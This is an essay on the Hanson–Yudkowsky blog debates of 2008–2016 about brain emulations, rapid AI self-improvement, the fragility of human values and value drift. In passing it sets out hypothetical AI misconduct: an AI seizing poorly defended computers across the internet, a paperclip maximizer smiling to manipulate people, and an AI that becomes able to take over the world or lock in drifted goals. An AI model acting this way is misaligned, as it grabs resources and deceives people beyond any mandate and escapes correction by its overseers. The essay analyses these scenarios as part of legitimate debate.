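# Brain Emulations, AI and Value Drift: The Online Debates of 2008–2016

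## The writers, the blogs and the two futures they had in mind

Between 2008 and 2016, a small group of writers on a few closely linked blogs argued about who or what would inherit the future, and whether it would matter if their values differed from ours. Robin Hanson, an economist, expected computer copies of human brains to take over most work and, after many rounds of copying, to care about different things than we do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote on the theory of artificial intelligence, expected a single AI to improve itself so quickly that its goals would determine the future. Both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century. They disagreed about the form it would take and how many of our present values a good future must preserve.

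### The blogs and the people

Overcoming Bias began in November 2006 as a group blog on how to think more accurately, with Hanson and Yudkowsky as its main writers. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky's posts were used to seed a new community site, LessWrong, in February 2009, and Overcoming Bias continued as Hanson's personal blog. The EA Forum's entry on LessWrong dates the founding to early March. Around 2013 several prominent members left to write their own blogs, including Scott Alexander, who started Slate Star Codex. By 2015 and 2016, as Bloom recounts in *A brief history of LessWrong* (2019), activity on LessWrong had fallen so far that some people declared the site dead. The debate is therefore spread across several sites, partly in essays and much of it in the comments below them.

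Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University. He trained first in physics and spent nine years on AI and related computer research, at Lockheed, NASA and elsewhere, before turning to economics. In these debates he tended to apply standard tools, mostly from the study of economic growth, to very odd topics. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It began in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. He worked mostly on what he called Friendly AI, an AI whose goals are reliably good and stay good as it modifies itself.

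Carl Shulman wrote guest posts in the 2008 debate and pressed Hanson hard in the comments, mainly on whether the first group to own brain copies could use them to take control of the world. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, was trying to build a general AI himself and did not share the Singularity Institute's alarm about building one. Vladimir Nesov contributed regularly to LessWrong and helped edit its wiki. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist writing under a pen name, came to the subject as a reader of Overcoming Bias. In *Book Review* (2016), a Slate Star Codex post on Hanson's book about brain copies, he recalled that he had first reacted to Hanson's ideas, around 2008, with "No way! Impossible!", and said that Hanson had since influenced him more than almost anyone.

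### Ems

An em, short for brain emulation, is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. The older word is "upload", and Hanson has used both for the same thing. Long before the blogs existed, Hanson (1994) wrote *If Uploads Come First*, an article for the magazine *Extropy* that describes how people might make an em and contains much of what he argued later.

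To make an em, researchers need a model of how each small part of a brain (a synapse, a cell or a cluster of cells) changes its state in response to the signals it receives. They also need a scan of one real brain that records the current state and connections of every such part, though the scan might well destroy the original. Finally, they need a computer large enough to run all the small models together. In one calculation, Hanson assumed that a brain running at ordinary human speed would need 10^15 instructions per second and 10^15 bits of fast memory. If the small models are good enough, the em should respond to a question much as the scanned person would have. Nobody has to understand how a brain produces thought. Hanson compared the task to moving a program onto a new type of computer, whereas designing an AI from scratch is more like writing the program. A programmer can move a program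 without knowing how it works, provided that he knows the language it was written in.

Hanson expected some people to doubt that ems would feel anything. The economic argument doesn't depend on whether they do, because an em that behaves like a skilled worker can do the work either way.

The argument depends on copying. Copying an em's state into a second computer produces a trained adult who can start work at once. Hanson's example was a contract lawyer. Suppose she has no particular wish for more people like herself, but an investor offers to pay for a copy, who will have to start with nothing. The lawyer may reasonably agree if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether the copy can earn enough to cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above this minimum, the copy can even begin life in debt for her own hardware and repay the loan from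 her earnings.

In an invented example, human contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, an em's hardware and power cost $10,000, and this lawyer would accept life on $12,000. She can undercut her human rivals and still do well. So can each further copy, at a slightly lower wage, until the wage reaches about $12,000 and copying is no longer worthwhile. A few such people are enough, as long as they cannot agree to hold wages up and nobody stops them by force. Eventually there are more contract lawyers than before, a large share of them are copies of one woman, and many of the original lawyers have lost their jobs. Hanson noted that early ems would lack ordinary bodies, that most jobs take time to learn from co-workers, and that a large family of near-identical workers might do badly in trades that depend on fresh ideas. He expected these limits to slow the fall in wages without preventing it.

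Hanson expected total wealth to rise steeply, so that people who owned shares or land could stop working and still grow richer. In 1994 he advised readers to diversify their assets, and he advised politicians to tax ems and copying rather than ban them, if they had to do something.

The article also raises the issue behind the later quarrel about values. Wages could stop falling at subsistence, where ems who earned any less could not keep themselves running, or at a limit set by values, if hardly anyone capable were willing to make copies for so hard a life. Hanson agreed that the second limit would hold if people's values stayed as they are, but he did not think they would. Among biological humans, evolution works too slowly to keep up with a changing economy, but ems could multiply as fast as factories built computers, and a copy starts with exactly the values of its original. Copies of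 the few people most willing to work for low pay would soon make up most of the population. After that, Hanson wrote, the pace of change would depend on how fast values "could drift with age" or adjust to extreme circumstances. In the long run he expected the population to consist of ems whose choices earned their line of copies the best financial return, and who saw the end of one copy as hardly worse than forgetting a party after too much drink.

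He also set the end of this era at the point when people could build human-level AI at a competitive price or redesign brains at a high level. He found it "particularly hard to project" beyond that point.

### Foom

Yudkowsky thought that AI written by programmers would probably arrive before ems. He then expected one AI to improve itself very quickly and leave the rest of the world behind, which the blogs called "foom". He explained his reasoning in a series of posts that now form much of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), an e-book from MIRI.

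Yudkowsky began by distinguishing the thing that does the improving from the thing it improves. Human brains have produced science and technology at an accelerating rate, but the brains themselves have hardly changed since the invention of farming. He counted writing and the scientific method as large steps because they help people think better, but they leave the brain's underlying design unchanged. An AI that understood its own design could improve it, and each improvement would make the AI better at finding the next one.

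Yudkowsky used bonds to illustrate how growth can compound. An investor who spends the interest each year gains the same amount every year, so total returns follow a straight line, *y = mt*. If he buys more bonds with the interest instead, his gains are proportional to what he already has, *dy/dt = my*, which gives exponential growth, *y = e^(mt)*. Human technology already grows roughly exponentially, with researchers whose brains run at a constant speed. Yudkowsky asked what would happen to the curve when the product of the research was also doing the research. He mentioned *dy/dt = e^y*, whose solution reaches infinity in a finite time, but said he did not mean it literally. He offered no numerical forecast because he thought jumps and bottlenecks would spoil any smooth model.

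This kind of feedback can also die out. Yudkowsky's example was an optimizing compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. If a compiler optimizes its own code and becomes 20% faster, it can search a little longer for improvements in the same time. That might bring the total gain to 24%, then to 24.8%, and so on towards a ceiling of 25%, with each gain a fifth of the one before. EURISKO, a 1980s program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, could revise its own rules of thumb, including its rules for revising rules, but it also stalled. If each gain instead leads to a larger one, growth accelerates, like the chain reaction in a large enough pile of uranium. Yudkowsky thought a gentle path between these two outcomes was unlikely, because the returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate.

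He listed other possible sources of a jump. An AI might multiply its hardware in minutes by seizing poorly defended computers across the internet or legally renting a great many. Computer chips also perform steps millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a program that thought well at all might think very fast. He thought the decisive moment would come when the AI could do AI research as well as the people who built it. Hanson, restating the argument in order to reply to it, described a machine that goes within days from less than human intelligence to enough to take over the world.

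Both futures involved rapid change. Hanson extrapolated from earlier transitions, such as those to farming and industry, and thought the next one would take a few years at most and leave an economy that doubled in size every week to month. But he pictured many firms and countries growing together, with the leading em project perhaps a year ahead of its rivals, while Yudkowsky pictured one system that did not need other firms or countries.

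### Terminal values, value drift and singletons

A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, explained it through a man whose sister has pneumonia. He wants to give her penicillin, but only because he expects it to cure her; if he learned that it would kill her, he would fight to keep it away from her. Her life he wants without any such condition. Yudkowsky also put the idea in the terms of decision theory. Terminal values appear as a utility function *U*, which gives each outcome a number, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility:

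*EU(action) = Σ U(outcome) × P(outcome | action)*

If the sister's survival counts as 1 and her death as 0, and penicillin raises her chance of survival from 0.3 to 0.9, then the expected utilities are 0.9 with the drug and 0.3 without it. New medical evidence would change the probabilities, and with them the wish for penicillin, but not *U*. Hanson used the word "values" more loosely, defining it in a note to the 1994 article as all preferences, desires and moral convictions. Willingness to work for low pay therefore counts as a value for him, though Yudkowsky might see it only as a means to some other end.

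Value drift happens when the agents who shape the future come to want different things without anyone having chosen or endorsed the change. For example, a town might set up a charity to feed its poor. If each generation of trustees cares slightly more about the charity's handsome building and slightly less about the meals, the charity might be running a museum after a century, though no trustee ever decided that it should. If the trustees had debated the matter and voted for a museum, the charity's values would have changed, but not by drift. Shulman used the phrase "value drift" in November 2008, when he suggested that a group of ems could prevent drift among its members by regularly going back to saved copies of them.

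The third term, "singleton", comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. A stable national government is something like this within its own borders, in that it collects taxes and puts down private armies while its citizens go about their separate business. No such agency exists for the whole world. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful AI would qualify. LessWrong's *Singleton* page adds that a singleton need not support a civilization, and might destroy it on coming to power. The idea matters here because a singleton could in principle hold values in place, or steer how they evolve, where a world of competitors could not.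 Bostrom counted this power among the advantages, but warned that a singleton that goes bad takes a whole civilization with it.

### The main exchanges

- November and December 2008: Hanson and Yudkowsky debate foom and ems in a long series of posts on Overcoming Bias, with guest posts by Shulman and the economist James Miller.
- 29 January 2009: Yudkowsky publishes "Value is Fragile", his case that a good future must inherit human values in detail.
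- 2010: an exchange on value drift itself, and whether anyone should try to stop it.
- June 2011: Hanson and Yudkowsky debate foom in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm in New York.
- 2013: MIRI publishes the e-book, which adds a transcript of the Jane Street debate, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a technical report by Yudkowsky.
- 2016: Hanson publishes *The Age of Em*, a book-length forecast of an em economy, and Alexander reviews it on 28 May.

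Much of this material is about growth rates, computer hardware and how firms behave, and long stretches of it don't mention ethics. But the writers keep returning to two questions. If the minds that run the future come to want things we don't, have we lost something we should have protected, or has the world just kept changing as it did for our ancestors? And if it is a loss, could anyone prevent it without sacrificing too much?

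## Yudkowsky's case that the future must inherit human values in detail

Yudkowsky posted *Value is Fragile* on Overcoming Bias on 29 January 2009. He argued that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals and "metamorals" reliably and in detail.

"In detail" rules out a short summary such as "make people happy", and "reliably" rules out a good copy that decays as a mind rewrites itself. Yudkowsky didn't define metamorals in the essay, but he seems to have meant the standards by which people judge their own morals and decide to change them. Someone who grows up accepting slavery and later comes to think it wrong has changed his morals, and something in him counted the change as an improvement. Yudkowsky held that this "criterion of improvement" exists only in human brains. A mind without it could still change its values but would have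 no tendency to improve them.

Yudkowsky admitted that the essay gives the conclusion without most of the argument, which he said took up 75% of his earlier posts. It does reply to one imagined opponent and give a few examples of minds that are nearly human but lack one thing.

### The cosmopolitan

Yudkowsky's opponent is happy to let the future develop without human direction. He can imagine a galaxy full of agents who are nothing like us and are deeply interested in their own goals, and he thinks it bigoted to insist on human ones.

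Yudkowsky said that he would welcome such a galaxy too, including beings whose pleasures he couldn't share and whose life stories he couldn't follow. But he thought it would come about only if things went right. He expected the future to be dull if nobody took care over which values were passed on. His usual example was a universe filled with paperclips by a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that always picks the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips.

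The cosmopolitan presumably doesn't want the paperclips, so he has preferences about the future after all. If he wouldn't welcome a galaxy of busy machines that feel nothing, he wants there to be someone who has experiences. If he also wouldn't welcome beings who feel one intense, unchanging pleasure forever, he wants variety as well. Yudkowsky's own list also included learning, free choice and some contact with a world beyond one's own feelings. He argued that these standards, though they sound universal, are as much a product of human brains as the tastes we readily call provincial, and that most possible minds would lack them.

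The last step in the argument is that valuable things come about because some agent values them and acts accordingly. If no agent with any power wants variety, nothing pushes the world towards it, and nobody is left to want it back. So anyone who hopes for a strange and wonderful future has to make sure that their taste for strangeness has some influence on it.

This works well against anyone who claims to have no preferences about the future, but less well against someone who says he has only a few and that many kinds of mind would satisfy them. To answer him, Yudkowsky had to show that the future is unlikely to satisfy even a few preferences by chance.

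### Boredom

Yudkowsky's main example was boredom. Earlier the same month, in *In Praise of Boredom*, he had named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three human qualities he would put first. He thought that if the future lost any one of them, it would lose most of its expected value, and that we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these three.

Only some kinds of repetition bore humans. We don't tire of breathing or of thinking as such, though both involve doing the same thing over and over. We do tire of playing one level of a video game, and changing the colour of the pixels doesn't help. Yudkowsky's rough rule was that we want novelty at the levels between the basic processes that keep us alive and the very general ones that make us who we are. He counted something as novel if we can still learn from it.

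Yudkowsky agreed that any intelligent agent needs to try new things, or it will get stuck with a poor method, but he argued that it should explore only while the expected gain exceeds the loss. Suppose, for illustration, that a paperclip maximizer makes 100 clips an hour and has 10,000 hours left. An hour spent looking for a better method means 100 fewer clips. If that hour has a 1 in 100 chance of turning up a method that makes 10 more clips an hour, the average gain is about 1,000 clips, so the machine should look. Once it has found the easy improvements and the chance has dropped to 1 in 10,000, the average gain is about 10 clips, so it should stop looking and use its best method until the end. A person, however, will try a new restaurant even when he expects the old one to be better. Evolution may have given us boredom because exploring helped our ancestors, but we now want novelty for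 its own sake, which makes it a terminal value.

In *Value is Fragile* he applied this to a mind that has almost every human value except boredom, so it finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. A second mind cares about the feelings of discovery, love and friendship, but not about whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels as if it has helped a friend without helping anyone. A third makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know whether this last mind was possible. From these cases he concluded that value is fragile as well as complicated. He claimed that there are several values whose loss alone would be fatal, though he didn't claim this of every value.

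Hanson first responded in a comment on the boredom essay, asking whether this was "the Eliezer concept of boring" rather than the human one. He said plenty of people are content to keep winning in the same way year after year, and that if they want a new car or a promotion, it is for the status novelty brings, not to learn anything. Other readers answered that such lives only look repetitive from a distance, since the same people don't watch the same film every time they go to the cinema. I think the readers were right that hardly anyone could stand real repetition, but that doesn't settle Hanson's doubt about why people want novelty. If they want it mainly for status, then Yudkowsky has misdescribed the value he says must survive, and by his own account a small error in such a description can do great harm.

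Another commenter argued that boredom is useful to any agent that is still exploring, so it should turn up widely without anyone's help. Yudkowsky answered roughly this point in 2011. He said that ideal decision makers might well converge on one way of balancing exploration against exploitation, but that this would lead to a future we would find worthless. A third commenter disagreed about what is good, which no fact about AI can settle. This commenter saw no reason not to turn everything into pure pleasure once we had met our other obligations, such as preventing suffering elsewhere.

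### Sympathy, and aliens who evolved

*Sympathetic Minds*, the companion essay, is about how a mind without sympathy would treat us. Yudkowsky distinguished empathy, which is predicting another mind by putting your own into a similar state, from sympathy, which is being glad or hurt when the other is. He guessed that sympathy began with relatives and spread to allies, because an animal that winces when its friends wince will avoid harming them in many situations. Humans predict each other through empathy because a brain is too complicated to work out from scratch, and evolution needed only a small further step to produce sympathy.

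An AI could model a person the way an engineer models a bridge, without ever feeling anything on that person's behalf. A paperclip maximizer that still needed human help might learn to smile at the right moments, but only as a way of controlling us. Unsympathetic aliens might trade with us and keep treaties out of fear of reprisal, but they would never be friends with us or with one another. So being able to trade with a civilization doesn't show that anything we care about is going on inside it.

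Yudkowsky thought some alien minds were more likely than others to share human traits. In the comments on the fragility essay, he rated the chance that an evolved species would have something like pleasure and pain as high, a human sort of boredom as medium, and a sense of humour as low. For a paperclip maximizer that came out of self-improving code or careless programming, he rated the chance as medium for pleasure and pain and low for the other two.

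These ratings are hard to reconcile with the thesis as he worded it. An alien species inherits nothing from us, yet he gave it a fair chance of having two of the things he cared about most. His story *Three Worlds Collide*, which he began posting within days of the essay, shows the difficulty more clearly. A human ship meets one species that eats its own thinking, feeling children and regards this as central to morality, and another that wants to abolish all suffering, including ours. The human characters are horrified, but they care what happens to the aliens, especially the children. A later commenter said that this flatly contradicted the thesis. Someone replied that the story is an allegory about disagreements between humans and is not about real aliens.

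The commenter has a point, even if the story is an allegory. The thesis is more plausible if limited to minds that people build and what those minds do with the universe. Evolution produced something like our values at least once and might do so again under similar pressures, but no such process would restore boredom to a mind whose programmer left it out.

### A toy model of fragility

The word "fragile" makes a claim about how the parts of value combine, and a toy example helps to show what the claim is. Suppose that a future has ten features, such as consciousness, variety and friendship, and that we score each from 0 to 1. Call the scores *f₁* to *f₁₀*. We could work out the worth of the future by multiplying them:

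*W = f₁ × f₂ × … × f₁₀*

Or we could take their average:

*W = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f₁₀) / 10*

| What happens to the scores | Worth as a product | Worth as an average |
|---|---|---|
| All ten stay at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One falls to 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| One falls to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| All ten fall to 0.9 | about 0.35 | 0.9 |

If worth is a product, losing one feature destroys everything. If it is an average, the same loss costs a tenth.

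Multiplying the features together is the right model only if each one is necessary, so that no amount of the others can make up for its absence. This is plausible for consciousness, since a pleasure that nobody feels isn't worth anything however varied it is. It is much less plausible for humour. Yudkowsky's claim that only some losses are fatal suggests multiplying a few features and averaging the rest. If we multiply consciousness, variety and the average of the other eight features, a future lacking only humour scores 7/8, and a future without consciousness still scores 0.

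Few people set out to abolish variety, but Yudkowsky expected optimization to produce a score of exactly zero. A powerful mind that gives a feature no weight will use the matter and energy that the feature needs whenever they would add anything to its other goals. The feature survives only if it happens to help with those goals. The loss is permanent only if nobody else has enough power to repair it. One commenter accepted the argument for a singleton pursuing a single goal, but expected competing agents to produce a more complicated world. The toy model therefore fits foom far better than it fits a world in which many agents want different things.

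Most of the value can also be lost when its components simply add up. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) pictured human psychology as a sum of components, *U₁* to *U₂₄₅*, and imagined programmers who manage to give an AI only the first ten. If we assume that the components have equal weight and that the AI drives the rest to zero, each omission loses only 1/245 of the value, but the 235 omissions together leave just 10/245, or about 4%.

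*Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short unsigned note, argues that small changes to a set of values usually have small effects, at least where outcomes vary smoothly with the values. But some changes that look tiny are disastrous. If someone puts a minus sign in front of the whole description of the values, an AI will work towards the worst possible outcome. Whether an error is small depends on what a strong optimizer would do with it, and the length of the correction is a poor guide to that.

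### Leaving something out and adding something

The LessWrong post *On the fragility of values* develops this distinction in a toy model. *U* is the true measure of how good a world is, and it equals the lowest of a hundred component scores, so a world is only as good as its worst feature. *V* is the same measure with autonomy left out. An AI that maximizes *V* gains nothing by raising autonomy above zero, so *U* is probably zero as well. Up to this point, the post agrees with Yudkowsky.

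But suppose that the programmers get *U* right and then add something pointless, *W*, which is always between 0 and 1. Let *x* be the best world according to *U*, and let *y* be the world that the AI picks when it maximizes *U + W*. Since the AI prefers *y*,

*U(y) + W(y) ≥ U(x) + W(x)*

and therefore

*U(y) ≥ U(x) − 1*

because *W(x)* and *W(y)* differ by at most 1. If a good world scores 1,000 on *U*, the addition costs at most a thousandth of it. In this model, human values are fragile while someone is trying to write them down, but fairly robust once the full description is in place.

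The same distinction applies to descendants. A civilization that keeps everything we care about and adds a mild interest in stamps has lost almost nothing by our standards, while one whose only change is to drop consciousness may have lost everything. Counting the differences between their values and ours is therefore not enough to measure the loss.

Several readers disputed the first half of the model. One pointed out that the modern world makes a great deal of carbon dioxide without trying to, so something nobody aims at needn't fall to zero. The reply was that industry mass-produces only a few of all the possible molecules, and most things nobody aims at never get made. Another reader objected to taking the lowest score, because an AI that did so would give up enormous gains elsewhere to avoid a tiny loss in its weakest feature. That is a good objection to using the formula as a plan for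 an AI, but it doesn't affect the point about omissions and additions.

A later commenter said that the fragility comes from the method used to convey the values, not from the values themselves. You will probably get a twelve-digit number wrong if you memorize it and write it down in one go, but probably not if you write each digit as you hear it and can ask for corrections. He argued that training an AI is more like the second method, and that most children end up with good enough ethics this way. This seems to me the strongest objection to the model, since it doesn't depend on how the features combine. But it assumes that someone can still correct the AI after the mistake becomes visible, and Yudkowsky expected that nobody could in a foom.

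The robust half of the argument also has a limit, because it holds only when the addition is small. Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to LessWrong, showed this in a 2010 post distinguishing complexity of value from complexity of outcome. He imagined an alien with all the values of an ordinary human plus an overwhelming desire to fill the universe with pure pleasure. While that goal is out of reach, the alien behaves much as we do. With enough power, it would make the future very simple, even though its values are more complicated than ours. Dai suspected that something similar might be true of us, since a galaxy's worth of resources would easily satisfy most human desires, and the few left unsatisfied would then shape nearly everything. If he was right, perfect inheritance wouldn't guarantee the rich and varied future that Yudkowsky described.

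### Change that people would endorse

Yudkowsky's proposal for what a Friendly AI should do, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), was meant to leave room for moral change. He didn't want to keep human values as they were in 2009, though his argument can easily be read that way.

In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky started with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B, since he would choose it if he knew more. In a harder case, Fred wants to kill a man called Steve. He tells himself that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. A calmer and wiser Fred would be appalled by the plan, so Yudkowsky didn't count the killing as part of what Fred wants in the relevant sense. He called what we are "human"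 and what we wish we were "humane". His later term "metamorals" seems to refer to this wish to be better, which an AI that copied only Fred's present desires would miss.

CEV does this for everyone at once. The AI models what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were closer to the people they wished to be. It then acts where those wishes agree. Where it can't predict them, or where they conflict, it should leave the options open, and if the wishes are too chaotic overall, it should call a programmer or shut down. Yudkowsky meant CEV only as a starting point. The AI would first work out what humanity would like to replace CEV with, which might be a different kind of AI or no AI at all.

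He also expected the results to shock us. He thought that if Americans of 1800 could see America in 2000, even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage and might wonder whether ending slavery had been a mistake. He was sure that something about the far future would horrify us in the same way, because things would get better. He was therefore reluctant to let the programmers inspect the outcome and reject what they disliked. At most, he considered a "Last Judge" who could look once and answer yes or no, which would let the programmers stop the outcome but not adjust it.

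In 2009 Yudkowsky warned that the future crashes if we let go of the steering wheel. I don't think this contradicts his opposition to any small group deciding on everyone else's behalf. He wanted human values, including the wish to improve them, to keep guiding the future.

Yudkowsky set out his position as a bare list in *What I Think, If Not Why*, dated 11 December 2008 and later a chapter of the AI-foom e-book. In the usual case of foom, according to the list, people with shallow insight build an AI that improves itself haphazardly, and some of the changes that make it more capable also shift its goals. Eventually it becomes clever enough to guarantee that further changes will preserve its goals, which are then fixed forever. Yudkowsky worried about both drift and permanence, but most about drift followed by permanence. For example, an AI might begin with a rough aim of making people happy,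 shift to counting smiles while it is still changing itself haphazardly, and then protect that goal permanently.

The AI Yudkowsky wanted would also keep its goals through up to a billion rewrites, but he insisted that its makers must not give it their own favourite causes, whether libertarianism, socialism or making people happy. It should combine the views that each person would settle on after enough reflection, then replace itself with whatever had the most coherent support among those views. Hanson replied that even this indirect design imposes its maker's preferences on everyone else.

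Yudkowsky himself worried that perhaps only a fifth of humanity would turn out to be kind when extrapolated, and that the rest might vote to allow the torture of new minds or to shut the kind minority out. He saw no way to rule this out in advance without the programmers in effect taking over the world. A much later LessWrong summary that he helped to edit, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes CEV as something to attempt only if you are "extremely confident" that you can align an AI with a complicated target. The fragility argument, which concerns what we would lose by failing, doesn't show that CEV or any other method would succeed.

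### Whether there is one set of values to inherit

Dai raised a more basic problem in the comments on the fragility essay. He doubted that human values form a consistent whole, and said there is no principled way to derive a utility function from something that doesn't behave as if it had one.

Dai illustrated the problem with a simple program that picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. A utility function for this program would need *U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A)*, which is impossible. Another commenter replied that you can assign a high number to "picking A when the choice is A or B", and so on for the other pairs. Dai answered that if you allow this, every possible agent maximizes some utility function, and you can no longer learn anything from the theory about how a rational agent behaves.

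Dai was right about the program, and people do sometimes choose in circles. Yudkowsky could have agreed, since he had written in 2004 that human psychology doesn't run on utility functions, and CEV includes the term "muddle" for wishes that contradict each other. But the objection is still a problem for him. If our values need tidying up before an AI can inherit them, there may be several reasonable ways to do it, and an extreme optimizer could turn small differences between them into very different futures. One reader feared he would be horrified by a future built on the combined morality of all humans, even though his own morality is human too. Joe Carlsmith, who much later wrote a series of essays on these disputes, thought the idea of fragility should deepen the discomfort Hanson had expressed about trying to control the values of the future.

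Dai also sorted human values by what might preserve them without special effort. He thought that almost any intelligent agent would want power and resources, that minds of roughly human ability would tend to have curiosity and boredom, and that a fear of personal death would be likely only among creatures that can't copy themselves. He attributed our taste for Mozart to accident. Many values might therefore survive in a future that nobody planned. A commenter replied that this misses the point if losing a single critical value would ruin everything. That is fair if such critical values exist, but the doubters wanted Yudkowsky to show that they do.

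In a brief comment on the essay, Hanson said that he had read and considered all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with the "grand conclusion". He asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values in the first place, or whether good values become unlikely only in the stage after ours. Yudkowsky answered that we judge evolution's path to be fortunate by using the values it gave us, so there was no real miracle to explain. This explains why our origins look lucky to us, but not why the judgement should stop with our generation, since our descendants will presumably also look back on the path that led to them and think themselves lucky.

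## Hanson's case for accepting descendants whose values differ

In "Two Visions of Heritage", posted on 9 December 2008, Hanson described what he thought we inherit from the past and will pass on. He counted values as one part of this inheritance and expected them to keep changing. In 2010 he called the changed values of our descendants "ok (if not ideal)", and he took a similar attitude in all the posts below.

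### Values as part of an inheritance

Hanson included in our heritage all the innovations in living cells, human minds and the habits of hunting, farming and industrial economies. Competition produced most of them, usually a piece at a time, and beliefs and values came along with the useful techniques. A farming village, for example, might hand down its crop rotation along with its views on thrift and marriage, though no villager chose the combination.

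The newer layers of this heritage grow faster than the older ones, so people switch to the newer ones when they can. Farming replaced hunting in this way, and Hanson thought computer hardware might replace biological brains within a century. Ems would depend far less on our bodies and what hunters and farmers left us, but still heavily on the human mind and industrial habits. Later, people might make AIs by moving the content of existing minds into new architectures. He thought our generation would contribute mainly by avoiding disasters, so that the accumulated content survives and grows.

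Hanson contrasted this with what he took to be Yudkowsky's story, in which a small team of geniuses builds an AI that reinvents everything from raw data and keeps from the past only what the team told it to love. Yudkowsky answered that this didn't represent his views "even poorly". The contrast still suggests a reply to the fragility argument, though Hanson didn't state it explicitly. The argument is strongest when a programmer has to write values into an empty machine and forgets one. An em starts with everything its original cared about, including variety and other people, so it would stop caring about these only if something changed it.

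Hanson also suggested that some people alive now could become ems, escape ageing and live on as "ancients" at the margins of a world that had moved past them. He thought nobody would enforce a law that gave most future income to a few ancients, just as nobody would enforce one that let a few companies own every word and charge for each use. More limited rights, such as rights to land or sunlight, would probably last, because future people would need them to keep the peace among themselves. An ancient who produced nothing would then receive a tiny share of a vast income.

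A tiny share of a much larger economy could be plenty. Suppose someone receives $100,000 a year, a billionth of an economy that produces $100 trillion. If the economy grows a thousandfold while his share falls to a hundredth of what it was, he receives $1 million a year at the same prices.

### What Yudkowsky asked, and what Hanson answered

In the comments, Yudkowsky remarked that Hanson didn't seem very upset about values changing. He asked for an example of a change that might occur, and whether Hanson would regard any change as a disaster. His main argument was that if very few future agents share your utility function, you would expect the future to contain very little that you count as good. Hanson apparently didn't expect this, so Yudkowsky asked what good thing he thought would come about even if almost nobody valued it for its own sake. If the answer was "nothing", Yudkowsky argued,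 then Hanson had described a universe empty of value, and we should take almost any risk to prevent it.

Hanson replied that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be. He gave an example of a change in values: ems who are only mildly upset at dying when many other recent copies of them are still alive. He could see why they would feel this way, and it didn't seem terrible to him.

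This answers the request for an example. It also reasonably separates a forecast from a wish, since an economist can predict falling wages without wanting them. But Yudkowsky had asked how much the predicted future would be worth, and a forecast doesn't answer that question. Hanson didn't name any change he would refuse to accept, or any good he expected to survive without anyone valuing it.

His example is also an easy one. Suppose an em copies herself at nine in the morning, and the copy ends at five in the afternoon. The copy loses eight hours of memories, but her friendships, skills and plans continue in the original. Someone with ordinary values might be only mildly upset, because most of the usual reasons for dreading death are missing. In Yudkowsky's terms, the em's terminal values might not have changed, and she may be applying old values to new facts, as in his penicillin example.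 Ems who felt the same mild regret when the last copy of a friend ended would be a harder test.

Hanson could have given a better answer by challenging the question. Yudkowsky spoke of "essentially arbitrary future agents", but on Hanson's account our descendants are not arbitrary, because they inherit most of their content from us. Plenty of them might therefore still want knowledge, company and variety. But this answer holds only if the important values largely survive the process that changes values, and Hanson's heritage argument gives no reason why those in particular should survive competition.

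### Short lives and absent parties

Two weeks earlier, Hanson had defended a much less comfortable part of his forecast in "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap". He was replying to Shulman, who had imagined an employer training an em called Alice at great expense and making millions of copies of her. When her training becomes obsolete, the owners of the hardware want it back. Shulman asked whether the Alices would peacefully accept what he called genocide, or would use politics or violence to stay alive. He added that anyone who could control them enough to make them accept this could also use them to take over the world.

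Hanson thought that ordinary people could accept such a life if their culture supported it. He pointed out that people in poor societies have put up with mass slavery, starvation and the killing of old people who could no longer work, and that most of these societies were not totalitarian. He argued that people mind death less where life is valued less, and that we see it differently because we are rich enough to hold "luxurious attitudes".

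He also suggested practical ways to prevent revolts. Tracking devices like those in cars could let owners find and disable their hardware. Employers could bring in better-trained ems gradually, so that no large group became obsolete at once. They could train copies of one person for several trades, so that her line of copies would outlast any one trade, or let other copies of the same person own the hardware and decide when to switch it off. Some lenders might have to promise their ems a retirement, perhaps endless life in a cheap, slow virtual reality. But Hanson expected cultures that had few revolts without such promises to have a considerable advantage.

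The historical examples are decent evidence that people can live under such arrangements without constant rebellion, but poor evidence that the arrangements are acceptable, because we don't normally treat a slave's submission as consent. In the comments, Hanson argued for accepting the arrangements based on what the ems themselves would choose.

Shulman cited an earlier post, "Morality Is Overrated", in which Hanson had favoured deals based on what people want over appeals to morality. Shulman said that largely selfish humans making a deal among themselves would probably want to avoid this em future. Hanson replied that if people who might exist could join the negotiation, they would prefer a chance at a short life to no life. He added that, without externalities, the result of a free labour market should be Pareto optimal, so no deal could make everyone better off.

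An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. The standard argument is that people keep trading as long as both sides gain, so a free market that works perfectly reaches a Pareto optimal outcome. An externality is a cost or benefit to someone outside the deal, such as the damage a revolt would do to bystanders.

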